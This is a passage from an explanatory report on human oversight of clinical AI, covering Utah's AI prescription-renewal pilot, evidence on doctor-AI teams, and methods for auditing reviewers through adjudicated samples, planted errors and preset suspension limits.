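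At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and send the other 280 to a doctor. If doctors also checked a tenth of the recommended renewals, they would review 352 cases instead of 1,000. But a doctor would have wanted more information before approving about 65 of the 720 renewals, and the sample would include only six or seven of those. Some of the 65 would be harmless, so the state needs to know how many patients could have been hurt.

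Agreement is also weak evidence because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, the AI and the doctor could make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal such an omission. The state has begun its own review, and it would learn most from doctors who look up those records and reach their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

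Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. According to TechTarget, the board objected that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician must decide whether the drug caused it. The system can include questions about side effects, but it can't examine a rash. But some doctors already renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so a fair test would compare the AI with how Utah's clinics now handle renewals, including their mistakes.

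### When correction makes a better AI worse

In a JAMA essay in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenged the assumption behind these arrangements, that a doctor's review is a safeguard to keep where possible. According to Medical Economics' summary, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that AI already beats doctors at tasks such as taking a history and making a diagnosis, and that once it does so consistently, a doctor who corrects it is likely to make its results worse. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in some, and perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030. One co-author runs the AI health company Curai Health, and another has investments in it and in OpenAI.

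Their main support is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

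Automation bias can't make people do worse than the AI alone, so the loss must come from people overturning its correct answers. Emanuel and his co-authors blame distrust of algorithms and a decline in skill from using them, though the evidence for that decline is mixed.

The g-AMIE study fits their argument, since reviewers' edits to the AI's diagnoses did more harm than good, while their edits to the early-career doctors' diagnoses tended to help. The Penda trial gives weaker support because, although officers often failed to act on good advice, nobody tested what would have happened if the software had made the decisions.

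The argument has two important gaps. Most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, where the AI is given the relevant facts in words. In a clinic, someone has to notice that a patient is confused or that her belly is rigid. A doctor who overrules the AI may have information the AI lacks, and an experiment that gives the doctor and the AI the same text can't measure that advantage. One study that Emanuel and his co-authors cite also compared an AI with doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

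In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of the benefit may have come from adjusting the dose more often than a doctor has time to. The trial strongly supports letting software adjust insulin within agreed limits, but it doesn't support letting AI diagnose chest pain alone.

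Second, the comparison leaves out better ways to use the doctor. In an earlier hypothetical hospital, doctors corrected 40 of an AI's errors and overturned 90 of its right answers. Suppose that hospital required a second doctor to confirm each change. If the second doctor approved 80% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones, the hospital would gain 32 right answers and lose 27. Review would then be slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but it would require 130 extra checks per 1,000 cases. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it would directly address the cause of the loss, which is doctors overturning the AI's right answers.

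### Unusual cases, accountability and consent

An AI can be better than a doctor on average but worse on the cases where a doctor is most useful. The table illustrates this with invented results for 1,000 patients.

| | 900 common cases | 100 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 720 right | 70 right | 790 |
| AI alone | 855 right | 40 right | 895 |
| AI for common cases, doctors for unusual ones | 855 right | 70 right | 925 |

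Here the AI is far better than the doctors overall, yet using it for everyone would give 30 more patients a wrong answer than using it for common cases and doctors for unusual ones. The difficulty is recognising the unusual cases. If the software identified only half of them and treated the rest as common, the total would be 910.

There is some evidence that AI is weaker on unusual cases. Medical Economics notes that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine warns that AI may do well only on mainstream cases and miss warning signs a clinician would readily see. This is a reason for keeping doctors on the cases they handle better, but not for having them check every common one.

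Accountability is harder to settle with accuracy figures. A patient harmed by an AI's decision needs someone who can explain it, correct it and pay for the harm. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a doctor. But in a commentary that TechTarget quotes, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility if its errors injure patients. She also warned that a company could greatly change an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. A state could address both problems with a contract that names who pays and requires a new review after a major change. Continuing to require a doctor's signature would help less if the doctor approved hundreds of renewals a day.

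Patients' consent also depends on who acts. In Penda's first study, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form, partly because patients received the same care they would have had anyway. The officer made the decision and could answer questions about it. In a fully automatic renewal, the patient may have nobody to ask. She should know beforehand that no doctor will look at her answers, and how to reach one. Her consent means less if she can't afford a doctor, which is one of the problems the Utah pilot is meant to solve.

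### AI compared with delay or no care

Where no specialist is available, the human-alone standard has to be whatever patients would otherwise get, which may be a nurse's judgement, a six-month wait or nothing.

Suppose 20 people in a district of 1,000 have a treatable disease. A visiting specialist can see 200 people a year and recognises 90% of cases. If she sees people at random, she finds three or four of the 20. Now suppose a nurse first screens everyone with software that flags 75% of those with the disease and 10% of the others. The specialist sees the 113 people flagged and finds 13 or 14 of the 20. The software is less accurate than she is, but it helps her reach many more of the people who need her. Screening would do little good if the district couldn't treat the people found to have the disease, and the five people the software missed might ignore later symptoms because they had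 been told they were well.

Clinics have options other than AI. Before AI Consult, Penda used a simpler system of fixed reminders for common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that this system, together with other efforts to improve care, raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The reminders covered too few conditions to replace AI Consult, but a clinic with neither might benefit more from reminders at first. A telephone line to a distant specialist could also be a better choice than AI.

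The comparison also has to include how people would use the AI. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. A clinical officer who has examined the patient can give an AI facts that a worried parent at home might leave out. Good results from Penda's clinics therefore don't show that a chatbot using the same model is safe for people with no clinic.

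Without an AI renewal, a patient in Utah might see a doctor the next day or go a month without blood pressure tablets. The first five months of results measured how often doctors agreed with the system, which can't show whether patients were better off. The state could find out by offering the service to a random group of eligible patients first, then comparing them with those still waiting on how many days they went without their medicine, how well their conditions were controlled and how many had a serious side effect.

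## Testing whether review still catches errors

Most hospitals could report how often reviewers agree with the AI, as Utah did, because their software already records approvals. To tell whether review works, they also need to know how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. An audit can measure both while the system is running. A second person independently judges a sample of cases, and the hospital plants known mistakes in the reviewers' queue.

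### Two teams with the same agreement rate

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs and accept 960 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the AI got wrong | 40 | 200 |
| AI errors the reviewers corrected | 36 | 30 |
| Right answers they changed to wrong ones | 4 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong final decisions | 8 | 180 |

Team A has a good AI and catches nine in ten of its errors, while Team B has a poor one and catches fewer than one in six. A manager who saw only the agreement rates could not tell the teams apart. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a low rate of edits to drafts is just as ambiguous.

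Asking staff how much they trust the AI doesn't show whether they still catch its errors either, though researchers usually measure trust this way. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used people's own ratings, and only six checked whether trust matched how often the AI was right.

### What to log

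For every output, the system should log the AI's answer, the reviewer's final decision, when the output arrived, and when she opened and closed it. For an alert, it should also log any dismissal and when someone reached the patient. Most of this costs nothing to collect. The log lets the hospital track waiting times, overrides and dismissals by shift, and look for the signs of careless draft review described earlier.

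The reviewer's first judgement is harder to collect because she has to record it before she sees the AI's answer. A hospital that can't do this for every output can do it for a random one in 50. With 1,000 outputs a day and four extra minutes for each first judgement, that takes 80 minutes a day.

A reviewer's first judgement, made before she sees the AI's answer, helps explain why she accepted an AI error. If she was right at first, she knew enough to catch the error but deferred to the AI, so the hospital should look at how the screen presents the AI's answer. If she was wrong from the start, she may lack the knowledge to review that kind of case. The heart-sound experiment recorded first judgements, and without them it could not have shown that doctors abandoned right answers when the AI failed.

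### Finding out who was right

The log can't show whether the AI or the reviewer was right, and a study at UC San Diego Health shows why it is a mistake to assume the reviewer was. US hospitals must report whether their sepsis care meets a government standard, which requires someone to work through 63 steps using each patient's medical record. In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a language model and compared its answers with 100 results the hospital had already reported.

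The model and the hospital agreed on 90 of 100 cases. The physician who chaired the hospital's sepsis committee examined the other ten and concluded that the hospital's answer was wrong in four. In two cases, people had overlooked a clear note that a doctor suspected infection. The model also made plain errors, such as mistaking radiotherapy given to relieve symptoms for a sign that the patient was receiving only comfort care.

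An auditor who counted every disagreement as a model error would have put the model's error rate at 10%. If both were right in the 90 cases where they agreed, the model made six errors and the hospital four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital's usual process had three stages, with outside analysts followed by nurses and then a physician, so extra rounds of checking had not removed the hospital's errors.

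Other comparisons had similar results. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested models on scoring patients' long-term illnesses. The model was right in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with a consensus of human raters. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the routine data used to test its model did not match the values from a manual review.

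An audit also has to include cases where the AI and the reviewer agree, since both may be wrong. At San Diego, the physician rechecked a random nine of the 90 agreed cases and found no errors. That sample is too small to rule out a high error rate. Even if 28% of the agreed cases had been wrong, a random nine would have contained no errors about one time in 20.

The adjudicator, the person who judges the sample, should be qualified to make the decision and should not have done the original review. She should reach her own answer before seeing the AI's and the reviewer's, and should not be told which is which. A second adjudicator can judge some of the same cases to show how often experts disagree.

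Adjudicators should also record how much harm each error could do, because an average edit rate would not reveal which notes contain seriously harmful errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study that checked 356 notes written by an AI scribe. Clinicians typically edited only 9% of a note's text, but 5.3% of the notes (about 19) contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

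### Estimating the catch rate from a sample

Suppose reviewers handle 5,000 outputs in a five-day week, accepting 4,750 and overriding 250. Adjudicators check random samples of 200 accepted outputs and 50 overrides. They find that 2 of the accepted outputs were wrong and 10 of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Each group needs scaling up separately, because the audit checked a much larger share of the overrides:

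- Accepted errors: 2/200 × 4,750 = about 48 a week
- Errors correctly overridden: 40/50 × 250 = 200 a week
- Right answers wrongly overridden: 10/50 × 250 = 50 a week

The AI therefore made about 248 errors, and the reviewers caught 200 of them, or 81%. Simply adding the samples together would give 12 wrong decisions in 250, or 4.8%, but the estimated rate for the week is about 2%.

The catch rate is very uncertain because it depends on only two accepted errors. The true error rate among accepted outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Even if the override figures were exact, the catch rate could be anywhere from 94% down to 54%. At five minutes a case, the adjudicators would have spent nearly 21 hours producing this estimate.

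### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the hospital places in the review stream to see whether anyone catches it. Each one tests the reviewer, whereas nearly all of a random sample of accepted outputs will be correct. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), an opinion piece that doesn't test the method, recommends seeding to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. It also recommends fixed limits beyond which the machine must defer.

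Airport security has long used the same idea, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Once the screener has responded, or failed to, the system reveals that the threat was fake and records the result. This gives managers a catch rate for each screener, and the screener practice at spotting threats that almost never appear in real luggage.

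Airport screening shows that an organisation can plant errors during ordinary work, but good results there would not guarantee good results in a hospital. A screener looks for a visible object, while a doctor reading a draft may have to notice that a warning is missing. The closest medical experiments, by Biro and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues, show that planted errors can measure the catch rate, but they do not show that planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning departments to work with or without planted errors and comparing how many real errors each group misses.

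In a hospital where reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the range is about 67% to 89%. The table shows how the range narrows with more seeded errors, and how much review time they take at three minutes each.

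| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1 hour |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 2.5 hours |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 10 hours |

If the AI produces 1,000 outputs a day and 5% are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the 50 errors miss 10 a day. Reviewers who catch only 20% miss 40, although they might look equally busy. If reviewers score 80% on the 50-error test, the 95% interval for the number of errors they miss is about 6 to 17 a day.

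Reviewing 50 seeded errors a month would take only a quarter of one per cent of these reviewers' time. Preparing the errors may take longer, at over eight hours if each takes ten minutes to write. Testing reviewers individually would also take more time, because ten reviewers with 50 errors each would spend a total of 25 hours on them. A hospital could spread those tests over a year and meanwhile use the pooled result to judge the department.

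### Making seeded errors realistic

The result depends on which errors the hospital plants. Suppose it plants 25 wrong doses, of which reviewers catch 24, and 25 missing warnings, of which they catch 16. The overall catch rate is 80%. But if four in five of the AI's real errors are missing warnings, reviewers probably catch only about 70% of real errors, and 15 a day get through instead of the 10 implied by the 80% rate. The hospital should therefore plant the kinds of error its adjudicators find, in similar proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind.

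Seeding can also change how carefully reviewers check. If 50 errors were seeded in a month with 20,000 outputs and 1,000 real errors, reviewers would hardly notice the increase. If the AI made only 20 real errors, the same 50 would more than triple the number reviewers see, and they might check more carefully because they expect to find one. That may be good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate in a month without seeding.

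Seeding can't test whether reviewers catch a sepsis program's failure to flag a sick patient, because there is no output to review. The hospital has to check a sample of patients who had no alert. Adjudication is also still needed because it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

Seeded errors are safest in the record of a fictional patient or in an old case with a known answer and a changed identity. If a doctor approves the draft, nobody receives it. Seeding an error in a real patient's output is more realistic but more dangerous, because the reviewer may phone the patient or tell a colleague before the system can intervene.

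The software should keep a separate list of seeded outputs and block them from being sent, written to a medical record or passed to a pharmacy, whatever the reviewer clicks. As soon as she decides, it should show her the error and tell her it was planted. Each day someone should confirm that every seeded output has left the queue. If one is missing, seeding should stop until staff have found it.

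A hospital should test how nurses respond to urgent alerts by using past cases in a practice session. This will overstate how well they respond on a busy night, but planting a false sepsis alert on the ward could send a nurse away from a patient who needs her.

Reviewers should know that test cases are planted, but not when. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will warn each other about planted cases and the figures will become useless. Quick, individual feedback is more promising. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in San Diego in which emergency doctors who received prompt feedback on each sepsis case met the government standard for 82.9% of patients. Doctors who received the usual feedback, on a small sample of cases months later, met it for 70.1%.

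Much of that gain came from a rule about giving fluids, which doctors can also satisfy by writing down a good reason for giving less. The trial found no significant difference in deaths. A hospital that gives reviewers feedback should likewise check whether they catch more errors, not only whether their records look better.

### Setting limits in advance

Managers who decide what counts as a bad result only after seeing one will be tempted to explain it away. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists as a question for future research which measurements should trigger action, so a hospital has to set its own limits based on the harm an error could do. The table gives an example for the hospital with 1,000 outputs a day.

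| Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that start within the target time | Below 90% for two weeks | Add reviewers, or reduce the number of outputs |
| Seeded errors caught | 34 or fewer of 50 | Halve the outputs per reviewer and repeat the test within two weeks |
| Seeded errors caught in the repeat test | 34 or fewer of 50 | Suspend the system |
| AI errors in the random sample | Clearly above twice the rate before launch | Suspend the affected kind of output |
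| Right answers wrongly overridden | More than the AI errors corrected | Retrain or replace reviewers, and require a second opinion on overrides |
| Serious harm from an accepted error | One case | Suspend that kind of output until staff have found the cause |

The limit of 34 allows for chance. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors in the long run would breach it in about 3% of tests, compared with about 90% for reviewers whose rate had fallen to 60%. With monthly tests, good reviewers would still have roughly a three in ten chance of at least one breach in a year, so a single breach leads to fewer outputs and a second test. Good reviewers would breach the limit twice in a row in only about one in 1,000 pairs of tests, compared with about four in five for those at 60%.

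Halving the workload also helps to find out why reviewers miss errors. If the catch rate recovers, they probably had too much to do. If it doesn't, they may lack the knowledge to spot the errors, or the screen may be leading them to agree with the AI.

A limit based only on patient outcomes can stop a system that works. Suppose 40 of 100 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent it in 20 of them. Only 20 alerts will be followed by deterioration, so the positive predictive value will appear to fall from 40% to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that an effective response can look like a failing model. An adjudicator can avoid part of this problem by judging whether each alert was justified by what staff knew at the time. To find out whether the alerts help patients, the hospital needs to compare these patients with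 similar ones treated without alerts.

One named person should have the authority to suspend the system without asking the department that bought it. The hospital also needs a plan for covering the work the AI was doing, because managers will be reluctant to stop even a dangerous system if nobody can take over that work.

### How rarely hospitals check

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only six proposed ongoing monitoring to detect a decline in performance. This figure counts researchers' recommendations, so it doesn't show how many hospitals monitor their systems. Only 11 studies focused on putting AI into practice, and many of the others were experiments that left no running system to monitor.

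A smaller review of deployments, described by Yesil (2026) in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, covered 12 studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live is too strong, because a hospital may do checks that a paper doesn't mention, and its doctors may still have been approving each output. But approving outputs doesn't test whether approval catches errors, and the review found no formal arrangement for such testing.

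*From Algorithm to Bedside* likewise states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure. Testing before launch is much more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations that had bought AI tools from other companies, 92% said they had evaluated those tools. But the leaders meant different things by validation, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. An evaluation before launch also can't detect whether reviewers stop checking the tool's output six months later.

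### Telling the causes apart

Most warning signs have at least two possible causes that require different responses, so a hospital should identify the cause before retraining staff or replacing the model.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI rises | The AI has improved, or reviewers have stopped checking | Adjudicate a random sample of accepted outputs and plant errors |
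| Overrides rise | The AI has got worse, or reviewers have lost trust in it | Adjudicate a sample of overrides and count how many were right |
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors | Too many outputs, or too little knowledge | Compare quiet and busy shifts, using errors of similar difficulty |
| Reviewers accept more AI errors | They don't recognise the errors, or they give way to the AI | Compare their first judgements with their final decisions |
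| Reviewers catch most seeded errors but miss many real ones | The seeded errors are too easy, or staff can tell that they are planted | Compare the kinds of error, and ask reviewers to guess which outputs are planted |
| Reviews get faster | Staff have more practice or a better screen, or they are skimming | Compare times on easy and difficult outputs, and repeat the seeded test |
| Staff dismiss more alerts | More alerts are false, or staff have alert fatigue | Have a specialist judge a sample of dismissed alerts |
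| Fewer alerts precede deterioration | Staff are preventing it, or the model has got worse | Judge whether each alert was justified when it appeared |
| Waits get longer | More outputs, fewer reviewers or slower reviews | Compare arrivals, staffed hours and minutes per review with the original plan |
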